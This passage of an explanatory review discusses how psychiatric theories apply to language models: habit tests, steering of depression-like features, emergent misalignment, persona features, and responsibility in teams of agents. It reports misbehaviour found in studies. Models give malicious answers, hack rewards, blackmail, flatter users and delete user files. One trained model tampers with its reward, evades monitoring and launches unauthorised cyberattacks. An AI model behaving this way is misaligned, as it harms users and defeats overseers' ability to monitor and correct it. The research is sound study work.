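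Silencing is the most informative of the three tests. Text about habits already describes how they grow with practice, so forecasters might predict the excess-habit pattern for the other two tests. Silencing changes the agent while leaving its input the same, so extrapolation from the input can't explain the result.

Nobody has run this experiment. The main practical difficulty is finding a habit pathway separate from the agent's goal-directed parts, since the two are probably entangled in current language models. The predictions in the table are Schulz and Scheuber's own reading of the accounts. The table leaves out a third account, in which people tend to repeat what they did recently, because it makes the same predictions here as excess habit.

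An experimenter could avoid the entanglement by building the mechanism in, but this answers a different question. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) tried several ways to make a program check things compulsively. Penalising uncertainty, which sounds like a reasonable model of anxious checking, made the program check less because it rewarded decisiveness. A small fixed bonus for each check had no effect, and a large one made the program do nothing but check. Only a bonus that halved with each check produced varying degrees of checking. If the first check earns b, the bonuses add up to b + b/2 + b/4 + …, which never exceeds 2b, so the total reward for checking is limited.

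Experiments like this can show that a verbal theory fails when someone builds a working version of it, but not that an ordinary history of rewards would produce the mechanism, because the designers put it there.

An agent may also repeat itself for a reason that neither account of compulsion covers. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) inserted a failed call to a software tool, along with its error message, into transcripts that six small language models were continuing. This raised the probability that the models would write the same call next, out of four candidates, from 0.06 to 0.54. To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not indicate whether the call had worked. The presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of the effect.

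The models repeated the failed call mostly because they were copying text already in their context. The call had just failed, so reward had not built up a habit of making it, and misunderstanding the error message was not the main cause. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help. The largest model had only 1.7 billion weights, so more capable agents may behave differently. Still, a researcher who considered only the two human accounts, habit and misunderstanding, would have missed the main cause.

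### Control over rewards in a language model

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) reports one experiment of the kind the criterion requires, based on the helplessness studies. Schulz trained 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. In each of 64 rounds, both copies in a pair trained on the same eight two-letter answers, which Schulz had written in advance, and each received two rewards. One copy's rewards always followed the answer "B, then A". The other copy's rewards went to two of the eight answers regardless of what the answers were.

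In animal-learning terms, the copy whose rewards depended on its answers had control, although it had not chosen the answers. Both copies then learned a new task with a different format that required three answers in a row. The copy with control learned faster in all 16 pairs. Early in training, its probability of giving the correct sequence had risen by 8.67 percentage points more than its twin's (95% confidence interval 7.71 to 9.45).

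This is strong evidence that the way Schulz assigned the rewards affected later learning, because the copies had the same answers and the same number of rewards. It is much weaker evidence about helplessness. In a related experiment, where copies chose their own answers, Schulz added copies that received no rewards. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more on a new task than the copies without rewards. The copies without control gained 0.56 points more than the copies without rewards, a difference that could be due to chance. The copies without control were therefore hardly worse off, if at all, whereas the dogs without control had done far worse than unshocked dogs.

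The result therefore contradicts the learned-expectation account, which predicts that a lack of control causes harm. It fits the default-passivity account in that the difference arose in the learner that had control. But in that account, control protects an animal from the effects of stress, and the copies were under no stress.

Another, simpler explanation may be that any consistent push in training makes later learning faster. Training pushed the copy with control towards the same answer in every round, but pushed its twin in random directions. In the experiment with self-chosen answers, some copies trained directly on the answers that a copy with control had given, without its rewards. They gained 3.35 points over the copies that received no rewards, nearly as much as the 3.81 points gained by copies with control. The experiment with the 16 pairs had no such comparison, and adding one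 would be a good next step.

Schulz also did not run a told copy, so the experiment does not formally rule out extrapolation from training text, though it is hard to see what text would make a model learn faster. The copies with control started the new task 2.92 points ahead, which may have affected how fast they learned it. The model had also already learned to answer "B, then A" before the experiment, so the result may not hold for rewards that teach something new.

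### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber rated 43 studies that describe a machine in psychiatric terms or produce a comparable state in one. They used all three of their criteria: whether the machine's history caused a change, whether anything other than a process shared with people explains that change, and which account of the human condition the machine fits.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
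|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Other explanations ruled out | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Fit with one account | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

One study needed no rating on other explanations. Most studies compared the machine with an identical copy, but many recorded only a questionnaire score, so 25 only partly met the cause criterion. "Contradicted" means a study's own data supported another explanation. In 12 of the 13 studies with this rating, a description, an instruction or a change in the wording of the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

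No study of a machine trained on text used a test to rule out that the machine was extrapolating from that text, because none measured a forecast or ran a told copy. Nine studies avoided the problem, either because their machines had never learned from text or because the experimenters changed the machine's internals while keeping its input the same.

Only three studies compared a named account with its rivals, and none was conclusive. Fradkin and colleagues compared two accounts of disorganised speech in psychosis, and their results matched neither alone. Chalmers and colleagues compared reward-based accounts of depression with the idea that it comes from lost connections between neurons, but they counted symptoms afterwards instead of working out in advance what each account predicted. The third was Schulz's own experiment on control.

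A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, rated the studies using a codebook that Schulz and Scheuber wrote. GPT-6 Astra then rated all the studies again without access to the first ratings. The two models agreed on how to classify 41 of the 43 studies but agreed less about which other explanations a study had ruled out. No human checked the ratings, and two language models could easily make the same mistake, but readers can check them because Schulz and Scheuber published the passage behind each rating.

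Schulz's own experiment was in the sample and is one of the three that got furthest on the third criterion, so an outside rater would have been better placed to judge it. The search probably missed relevant machine learning work, because researchers in that field seldom use psychiatric terms. The exact counts are therefore less reliable than the finding that nobody had run a forecast or a told copy, which anyone can verify by reading the methods.

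### Predicting what a machine will do

These criteria are for people who want to learn about patients from machines. Eleven of the 43 studies came from AI safety, and none of them tested an account of a human condition. Schulz and Scheuber don't fault the studies for this, because the researchers were asking whether a model is safe, which doesn't depend on whether it works like a person.

Someone who uses a theory about people to predict what a machine will do can often test the prediction on the machine itself. Suppose a developer suspects, from reading about compulsion, that the office agent will go on ordering paper after the office has stopped using it. The developer can run the agent 100 times and count the runs in which it orders paper. If it does so in 30, the true rate under those conditions is probably between about 20% and 40%. That estimate holds whether the cause is a habit, poor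 knowledge of outcomes, copying from the transcript or stories about careless office workers.

A successful forecast spoils an experiment meant to teach us about patients, but it is good news for the developer, who can use other models to predict some kinds of misbehaviour with little effort.

The comparison with machine-to-human research becomes closer when the developer wants to rely on an untested prediction. Suppose the same agent has spent only a short time learning to pay a new supplier, and the supplier turns out to be a fraud. The developer can't tell from the 30 paper orders whether the agent will keep paying. If it kept ordering paper because of an excess habit, it should be able to stop paying after such brief training. If its goal-directed control is weak, it may well keep paying. The developer needs to know which process is at work, and the silencing test would be much more useful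 for this than another hundred runs with paper.

A developer might learn this by studying the agent directly, without any human account. But if the human condition is the only reason to expect a certain result in an untested situation, the prediction must follow from a part of the underlying process that the machine shares. Stress, for example, pushes both rats and people towards habits, probably through chemical changes in the prefrontal cortex. An agent could match the excess-habit account in every test in the table and still not become more habitual under pressure, because it has no such chemistry.

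The theory of the human condition also has to be correct. For decades, according to the standard theory of helplessness, a learner without control over its outcomes learned to stop trying. A developer who relied on that theory might have expected random rewards to make a model slower to learn than no rewards at all, but random rewards did not have this effect in Schulz's small models.

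## Looking for symptoms and traits inside the model

Nobody can yet reliably find a habit pathway like the office agent's. But researchers can find patterns inside a language model associated with guilt, desperation or villainy, and strengthen or weaken them. These experiments avoid the main problem with questionnaires and interviews, because researchers can change the pattern while giving the model the same text.

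### Finding a feature and testing what it does

A language model turns each piece of text it processes into a list of several thousand numbers, which are its internal activity at that point. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that tends to appear with something people can recognise, such as sarcasm or guilt.

The simplest way to find a feature for guilt is to average the model's activity over many passages that express guilt, then subtract the average over passages that don't. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that the slot-machine researchers used on Gemma and Llama, can find features without labeled passages. Researchers then name each feature based on the passages in which it is strongest, but this name is an interpretation and may be wrong.

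To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the pattern to its activity while it writes. If h is the activity and u is the pattern, one rule is

h ← h + λ(‖h‖/‖u‖)u

where ‖h‖ and ‖u‖ are the lengths of h and u, and λ sets the strength. Suppose the activity had only two numbers, h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the pattern was u = (1, 0), which has length 1. At a strength of 0.2, steering adds 1 to the first number, giving (4, 4). A negative λ pushes the activity away from the pattern.

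A feature can predict a behavior without causing it, so changing a feature and observing the effect gives stronger evidence than only reading it. In the slot-machine study, adding the pattern that predicted bets did not change the bets.

A feature may also respond to something other than what its name suggests. In *Position*, a paper arguing that research on human-like misalignment needs stronger evidence, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors that look for deception in a model's activity. They gave the model honest tasks that resembled deception, such as openly giving only wrong answers as a game, speaking as a medieval peasant, or translating somebody else's lie. The detectors often raised false alarms, which suggests that they were responding more to the text's style or topic than to any intention to mislead.

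Steering a model strongly in almost any direction can make it incoherent, so researchers need to compare the pattern's effect with that of a random pattern of the same size. Even if the two effects differ clearly, this shows only that the pattern can produce the behaviour. To learn whether the behaviour normally depends on the pattern, researchers have to remove the pattern and see whether the behaviour goes too. The effect may also come from word choice alone. Refusals often begin with "sorry", so a pattern for gloom could raise the refusal rate just by making that word more likely.

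Bianco and Shiller (2026) combine these methods in a study of Gemma-2-9B. Earlier experiments had found that some models change their choices when an option supposedly causes pain or pleasure. Bianco and Shiller look for where the model's activity carries this information, then steer or remove it there at different strengths. If stronger interventions have steadily larger effects on the choices, that activity is more likely to be part of how the model makes them.

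### Twelve symptoms in twelve models

Borsboom's network theory, in which symptoms keep each other going, seems well suited to this kind of test. In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues, including Borsboom, looked for such a network in twelve models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. (A different Lee led the slot-machine study.) They chose six symptoms of depression and paired each with an opposite symptom of mania.

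| Depression | Mania |
|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Manic mood |
| Low self-esteem | Grandiosity |
| Negativity bias | Positivity bias |
| Guilt | Lack of remorse |
| Risk-aversion | Risk-seeking |
| Self-harm | Hostility |

To find a feature for each symptom, Lee and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on sentences labelled with the symptoms they expressed. They then asked each model the same 30 questions about the symptoms in each of 50 rounds. When the model answered a question, it saw the other 29 questions and its answers to them from the previous round, but not its previous answer to that question. They steered one feature during the first 25 rounds and stopped steering for the last 25.

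In Qwen3-32B, the model they report on most fully, turning up one symptom raised others, and many stayed high after the steering stopped. The depression features rose together, as did the mania features, while the effects between the two groups were weaker. Lee and colleagues also used a statistical method to estimate which features in one round caused changes in the next. Most of the estimated links connected features of the same diagnosis, and many formed loops. In larger models, the links were stronger and denser, and the features were more active at round 50.

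The steering also changed the model's decisions. In one simulation, the model met another model that needed help. In a second, the two models played a resource-collecting game. A model with more negativity bias made fewer helpful choices and more aggressive, deceptive, apologetic and avoidant ones.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the state resists correction. They wrote prompts that activated one symptom feature or several, then told the model to respond in a normal and neutral way. The instruction reduced the features' activity less when several were active, even after adjusting for their initial activity. With one feature active, a model replied that it did not experience self-esteem, but with several it kept describing itself as unworthy. Larger models followed the instruction better overall, but the difference between one feature and several was also greater in these models.

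### What keeps the symptoms going

After round 25, the effects of the steering remain only in the text of the model's earlier answers, not in its weights or activity. A model given 29 gloomy answers and asked for a thirtieth will probably write another gloomy one, because that is how such a text would continue. Hiding the model's previous answer to the same question stops it from copying that answer, but it can still match the tone of the other answers.

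Suppose steering makes a model's answers gloomier than usual, and each later round without steering keeps a share c of the extra gloom in the round before. After 25 such rounds, c²⁵ of the extra gloom is left, which is about 7% if c is 0.9 but 78% if c is 0.99. Larger models generally keep more closely to the tone of a text, so their symptoms would last longer even if the features had no special connection with illness.

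In the first round, however, the steered and unsteered copies read the same text, so the text can't explain why turning up guilt also changed the answers about self-esteem. The two features must be connected somewhere inside the model. That connection may resemble one between symptoms, or it may only reflect how often people write about guilt and low self-esteem together.

Lee and colleagues discuss this as the objection that language models only match patterns. They accept that the results come at least partly from patterns in the training text, and reply that the network describes the mechanism that produces those patterns. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a text predictor has no internal structure worth studying. But they explain the network by saying that models learned how such ideas relate in language, which is close to the objection itself. A map of how people write about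 depression would also have dense links within each diagnosis.

Another possibility is that steering makes the model play a depressed or manic character. Lee and colleagues reply that "persona" is too loose a term to give testable predictions. That may be true of how people often use it, but Schulz and Scheuber's persona test would work here. An experimenter could tell an unsteered copy to play a depressed character for 25 rounds, then drop the instruction. If the same symptoms spread and persist in the same way, a character learned from text is enough to produce the symptom network.

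Their most specific reply concerns semantic coherence, a model's tendency to keep its text consistent. They argue that a prompt with one active symptom is more coherent than a prompt with several, so coherence should make the single symptom harder to correct. Most models with fewer than 4 billion weights behaved that way, but larger ones did the opposite. The argument depends on what counts as coherent, though. A passage expressing guilt, low mood and self-harm varies more than one expressing guilt alone, but it also gives a fuller picture of one recognisable person, and a sudden neutral answer might well be harder to reconcile with that picture.

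The experiment compared one symptom with several, so the number of symptoms could have affected the result, whether or not they reinforce each other. A better comparison would activate the same number of features in both conditions. One prompt would combine guilt with other depressive symptoms, and the other would mix symptoms from both diagnoses. The network theory predicts more resistance with the first prompt, but so does the idea of a consistent character, so the new comparison could count against the network theory but couldn't establish it.

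Researchers can test more directly whether word associations in text would produce the same network. They could count how often each pair of symptoms appears in the same passage in a large collection of ordinary writing, and compare these counts with the links inside the model. They could also give independent forecasters the answers from round 25 and ask them to predict the later ones. If both methods reproduce the network, the network adds little to what we could learn from existing writing.

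It would also help to repeat the experiment with groups of features unrelated to psychiatry, such as rain, cold and fog in one group and sunshine, heat and drought in another. If turning up the rain feature for 25 rounds leaves the model writing about fog for the next 25, then an effect that lasts and spreads to related features doesn't show that something is wrong with the model. The symptom network would be more interesting if its links were denser than those between kinds of weather that people mention together as often as they mention the symptoms together.

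The choice of symptoms makes this harder to settle. Lee and colleagues kept symptoms that a sentence can express and left out those that involve movement or mental processes, such as impaired attention. In people, some of the most plausible links between symptoms involve the kind they left out. Lost sleep, for example, makes a person tired whether or not anyone has written about it. The remaining symptoms are mostly ideas, and a link between ideas is especially hard to distinguish from a link between words.

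### Losing interest without losing ability

Anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure in things once enjoyed, is a central symptom of depression. In *Reward valuation in large language models* (2026), Melika Honarmand, Samin Mahdipour Aghabagher and Martin Schrimpf induced an effect in language models that they compare to anhedonia. Schulz and Scheuber cite the study as a case in which a change inside a model altered its choices but left its skills intact.

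So a loss of ability probably doesn't explain the new choices. But the experimenters might have activated a listless character that the model had learned from text, or made the model less sensitive to numbers in the prompt generally.

An experimenter could test whether the model is ignoring numbers by presenting the same amounts as fines. A model that has lost only its sensitivity to reward should still avoid the larger fines, whereas one that ignores numbers would disregard the size of both fines and rewards. To decide whether the change matches the human symptom, researchers would also have to say whether they take anhedonia to be a loss of wanting or of liking. Depressed people often rate sugar water as about as pleasant as other people do, yet many will work less for a reward. This fits a problem with wanting better than a problem with liking, and a model's choices can only provide evidence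 about wanting.

In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained models on invented decisions so that the models consistently chose the kinds of action a depressed or paranoid person might choose, without telling them to be such a person. The models trained on depressive choices showed wider depression-like shifts, including anhedonia. The lack of an explicit instruction makes the result more interesting, but a long series of withdrawn, hopeless choices also describes a character quite clearly. Comparing the trained models with a copy that had read the same decisions but not been trained on them would show how much the training added.

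### Desperation in Claude

The psychiatrist who interviewed Claude Mythos Preview had to rely on the model's answers. Anthropic also measured emotion features inside the model, and the system card describes one for desperation. This feature became more active while the model failed repeatedly at a task and less active when it found a shortcut. The pattern looks a lot like that of a person who grows desperate, cheats and feels relieved.

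But the signal alone doesn't show that the feature influences what the model does. The feature might only be following the story, since a record of repeated failures is the kind of text in which a desperate character would appear, and the failures stop when the shortcut works. To test whether the fall in the signal is related to cheating, researchers could compare it with what happens when the model finds an honest solution after the same number of failures. If the signal falls equally far in both cases, it is tracking the end of the failures.

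Steering gives better evidence that emotion features matter. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion features affect how often it hacks rewards, blackmails people and flatters them. Anthropic also had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Its preferences correlated with how strongly each activity activated the emotion features. Steering the model with a pleasant emotion while it read about an activity increased its preference for that activity.

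These experiments show that something we can sensibly name after an emotion helps to produce misbehaviour, but not that the model has the emotion. The same features respond to characters in a story who display the emotion, so they may encode the idea of desperation regardless of who is desperate. That may be enough to predict cheating. A rise in the signal could serve as a warning if it comes before the cheating and doesn't also happen whenever a user writes a sad story.

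Human motives are also easy to attribute to a model without evidence. In people, a need for approval might explain flattery, and training on human ratings could plausibly give a model something similar. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on LessWrong, tested this idea in Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards positive emotions made both models more sycophantic, as it had in Claude, but the features for compliance and seeking validation did not drive the effect.

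We also can't assume that a model will report a state that is changing its behaviour. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers steered models with a pattern for pain and gave them buttons that offered relief. Some of the buttons also harmed the user, for example by deleting files. The models never pressed a harmful button under a sham treatment, but in one set-up they did so in 36% to 52% of trials with the pain pattern.

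The researchers then asked the models about their state. After harmful choices, one model named pain in 5.8% of trials when the pattern was applied again, and in 15.2% when it read the same transcript without the pattern. Its answers therefore seem to have come more from reading the transcript than from the pattern. Another model never named pain in 1,212 trials with the pattern. An interviewer who asked these models how they felt could easily have missed a state that was making them delete files.

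The word "pain" also needs some caution, because the effect on the model's choices was not specific to pain. In the set-up where the pain pattern led to harmful choices in 36% to 52% of trials, a pattern for sadness did so in 55% to 56%.

### Emergent misalignment and how to count it

Safety researchers have mostly looked inside models for antisocial traits, and much of this work began with a surprising result. Jan Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. After this training, the model gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave people. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. In some models the rate reached about 50%.

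Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. The effect depends on the reason given for the examples. Training on the same code had almost no such effect when the requests explained that it was for a computer security class.

The percentage of answers counted as misaligned depends a good deal on the scoring method. Usually a second language model, the judge, scores each answer, and scores past a threshold count as misaligned. If the threshold is "below 30 out of 100" and many answers score exactly 30, changing it to "30 or below" could raise the rate sharply. When Gupta and colleagues varied the judge and the treatment of scores on the threshold, the rate for the same answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

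They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on material that was odd but harmless. After training on unpopular tastes in art and design, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet-related themes, 4.52% did. So a rate of about 5% after training on bad advice might come from training on anything unusual. A rate of 20% or 50% is much harder to explain this way, but we can't correct for the effect by subtracting 5 points, because the figures come from different models and scoring methods. Many of these studies also use only about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten.

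### The features of a villain

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) graded answers more strictly than Betley and colleagues had. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, and they checked samples by hand. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, money or cars still produced emergent misalignment. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

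Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect, and DAN, the rule-breaking character, began to appear in that model's written reasoning. A reward contains much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training strengthened something already in the model.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compared GPT-4o's activity before and after training on bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, it took 1,000 that had become more active, steered the model with each one, and selected the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. It limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. The feature with the largest effect was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, and the paper named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character,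 and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Most of the other strong features were related to sarcasm or fiction.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the passages most closely connected with the features, and often found stories about villains, domination and harm.

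A short calculation shows why training on bad car advice might make a model act like a villain. Suppose the model starts out treating a villain as a thousand times less likely than a helpful assistant to be the author of its answers, and that a villain would give dangerous advice 90% of the time and the assistant 1%. Each piece of dangerous advice then multiplies the odds of a villain by 90. The odds rise from 0.001 to 0.09 after one example, to about 8 after two and to 729 after three. Real training changes the weights gradually and needs many more examples, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

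The calculation still leaves unexplained why a model trained on dangerous advice would recommend robbing a bank. An incompetent mechanic would also give dangerous advice, but wouldn't recommend that. Training on subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than training on absurd advice, as one might expect if plausible errors suggest an author who means to deceive. However, the models trained on absurd advice gave more absurd answers, which the graders set aside as incoherent, so the difference may come from the scoring.

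A feature found by comparing a model before and after training might be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona patterns before any misaligned version of the model exists and testing them against random patterns of matching size. Wang and colleagues' steering of the original GPT-4o also suggests that the feature is a cause, since that model had never trained on the bad advice.

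A rival explanation, from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), is that harmful training may damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct and consistent. To test this, the paper proposes training a model on harmful examples while also training it to answer questionnaires in many other characters just as it did before. If the assistant still turns villainous, the damage isn't necessary for that change. If it doesn't, the villainy seen after ordinary harmful training may partly be a sign of that broader damage.

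### A villain or something like psychopathy

Psychologists call psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for gain) the "Dark Triad". Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, measured these traits in 318 people and then tried to produce them in language models. The participants answered questionnaires and did tasks that tested risk-taking, moral judgement and deception. The feature that best connected the three traits was affective dissonance, responding to others' suffering with inappropriate feelings such as pleasure.

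Lulla and colleagues then trained models on items from personality questionnaires. Training on as few as 36 items changed the models' behaviour on other measures, in ways that closely resembled the results from people with these traits. The changes carried over to questions the models hadn't trained on, so the models had not simply memorised the items.

We would expect this transfer if the models had learned to play a character. Someone who reads 36 answers by a callous person could guess how that person would respond to a moral dilemma. A told copy with the 36 answers in its context could do the same, and comparing it with the trained models would show whether training did more than supplying the answers. The human data could also help if some of the 318 people's results surprised psychologists, because reproducing a result that forecasters had failed to predict would be much better evidence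 than reproducing the stereotype.

Lulla and colleagues used two kinds of moral dilemma, which together can distinguish people who accept harm for a greater good from people who accept it regardless. In an incongruent dilemma, harming someone would do more good than damage. In a congruent one, the harm is wrong by any common standard. Suppose a person refuses to do harm in 9 of 10 congruent dilemmas but in only 4 of 10 incongruent ones. The difference, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, measures how much consequences affect their decisions. Someone who refuses only once in each set of ten scores 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Judged on the incongruent dilemmas alone, both would seem willing to harm people for a good result.

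The misaligned models in Wang and colleagues' study look more like a comic-book villain than a person with psychopathic traits. They boast of bad intentions, whereas people with psychopathic traits often hide theirs and can be charming. Training on about 120 examples of secure code also removed nearly all of the misalignment that insecure code had produced. Nobody can change a psychopathic personality that quickly, but models are easier to retrain than people in almost every respect, so the speed alone doesn't show which they resemble more.

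A better test would start from an account of psychopathy that makes an unusual prediction. According to one such account, people with psychopathic traits overlook signs of danger while concentrating on something else. In a 2010 experiment by Joseph Newman and colleagues, prisoners with these traits reacted less than others to a cue for an electric shock when the task directed their attention elsewhere, but reacted normally when it made them attend to the threat.

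An experimenter could give a misaligned model a task that will hurt the user, and put the warning about the harm either in a line the model has to use or in a passing remark. A normal copy of the model would have to notice the warning in both places, to show that it isn't too obscure. If the misaligned model has a fault like the one in this account, it should stop when the task makes it use the warning and carry on when it doesn't. A model playing a villain has no reason to stop in either case, and might do more harm when the warning is plain.

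## Carrying a remedy over from people to machines

A remedy that works on people can also work on a machine for a reason unrelated to the comparison that suggested it. A rest helps both a tired driver and an overheated engine, but it helps the engine by letting it cool. A fan would help the engine just as much, which suggests that its problem was heat. Such coincidences are one reason why predictive validity alone is weak evidence for a comparison. In a stricter test, the remedy should work on the machine for the same reason that it works on people, and another remedy that sounds just as sensible but has no such reason to work should fail.

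### A safety lead for a team of agents

The best example so far comes from a failing of healthy people rather than a disorder. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let people overhear what sounded like somebody having a seizure. According to *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026), 85% of those who thought they were the only listener stepped in, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it. The usual explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible for acting when more people could act.

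Teams of AI agents may have a similar problem. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams behaved less ethically than single agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used two software tasks from that study to look for the cause.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of the cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget. Catching the 27 cases needed to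 reach 95% would cost at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445 per patient, while an average of $1,000 per patient would cover treatment for only 14 of the 100.

A single agent did the whole job in some runs, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders that could not message each other. Each arrangement ran about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point.

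Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the teams as careful as a single agent. In the most direct use of the human theory, the manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished program's safety and able to change anyone's code. Other teams had a group chat, or the manager's written requirements for a safe program. The table shows the average gain over the plain team, in percentage points. In the news task, agents built a program to recommend 50 articles, and the safety score was the share that were not misinformation.

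| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Sepsis gain left after adjustment | News safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

Another model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the whole program, seen that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours removes 84% of the single agent's advantage and 76% of the safety lead's, but only 6% of the document's. The first two results are what one would expect if the plain teams did worse because nobody took charge. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious without making any of them responsible for the whole program.

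Several remedies that sound just as sensible did not reliably help. Having the coders review each other's work, or having separate reviewers or the manager review it, made little difference, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't work either. The human theory predicts this last failure, because it attributes the problem to a duty that everybody shares.

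The theory explains other results less well. It makes no clear prediction about a group chat, because agents could use one either to agree on who will act or to assure each other that somebody will. The chat raised the share of cases caught by 54 points with Mythos Preview and lowered it by 3 with Opus 4.6. In another arrangement, coders had to take any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do. This didn't work, although the theory implies that it should have, since one agent was in charge. It may have failed because the manager could not edit code and would hear of a problem only if a coder had looked for one. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that a team needs awareness of the safety goal together with the authority to pursue it.

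A plainer explanation is that each coder had been given one module, and models learn in training to stick to their instructions. Darley and Latané's listeners, by contrast, all heard the same emergency and had not been given separate jobs. An engineer who had never heard of the bystander effect might well have noticed that nobody had been assigned to test the whole program. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give a single agent one module and tell it that the other modules are finished and that no other agents are at work. If it still doesn't test the whole program, the narrow assignment is enough to cause the problem. If it does, the presence of other agents matters.

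The evidence for the mechanism is also weaker outside the sepsis task. In the news task, a safety lead alone hardly helped, and the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, a share that could be due to chance. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so runs with more testing may also have differed in other ways. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, although it had to quote evidence for every behaviour it recorded.

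In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with dubious aims such as evading sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single consultant's. Naming someone responsible has therefore worked in more than one kind of task, though only Claude models have been tested.

### Permission to cheat

Another remedy works on machines, but probably not for the reason the human comparison suggests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on training tasks became misaligned more broadly, much as models do after training on insecure code. The misalignment spread much less when the training instructions said that cheating was allowed. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried it in four other settings.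 In one, they trained a model on code that cheats on tests while the instructions asked for such code, which reduced how much the model learned to cheat.

The sociologist Edwin Lemert argued that someone whom others treat as an offender may come to see himself as one and go on to offend more. A boy who takes apples from an orchard where the owner lets children help themselves has no reason to think of himself as a thief. If a similar process occurs in models, permission works by protecting the model's self-image.

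The rival explanation relies only on the characters a model has learned from text. Examples of bad behaviour make the model more likely to act as a villain, because a helpful assistant would rarely behave that way. But if the instructions allow cheating, a helpful assistant might cheat as often as a villain would, so examples of cheating no longer make the villain more likely.

These explanations predict opposite effects from calling the model evil during training. If labels shape a self-image, the insult should make the model worse. If the instructions help by accounting for the bad behaviour, the insult should help as much as permission does, because an obedient assistant would then behave badly on request. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious,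 evil assistant". On ordinary questions, it was less misaligned than a model trained without the insult. This is fairly strong evidence against the comparison with labelling. An actor who plays a murderer at a director's request is probably a closer human case.

A changed self-image should also affect behaviour in most situations. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model the size of Claude Opus that was trained on 80 sets of tasks known to allow cheating. In simulations it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well in tests that had no clear grader. A person who had come to think of himself as a crook would presumably steal even when nobody was keeping score, so a changed self-image probably doesn't explain this model's behaviour.

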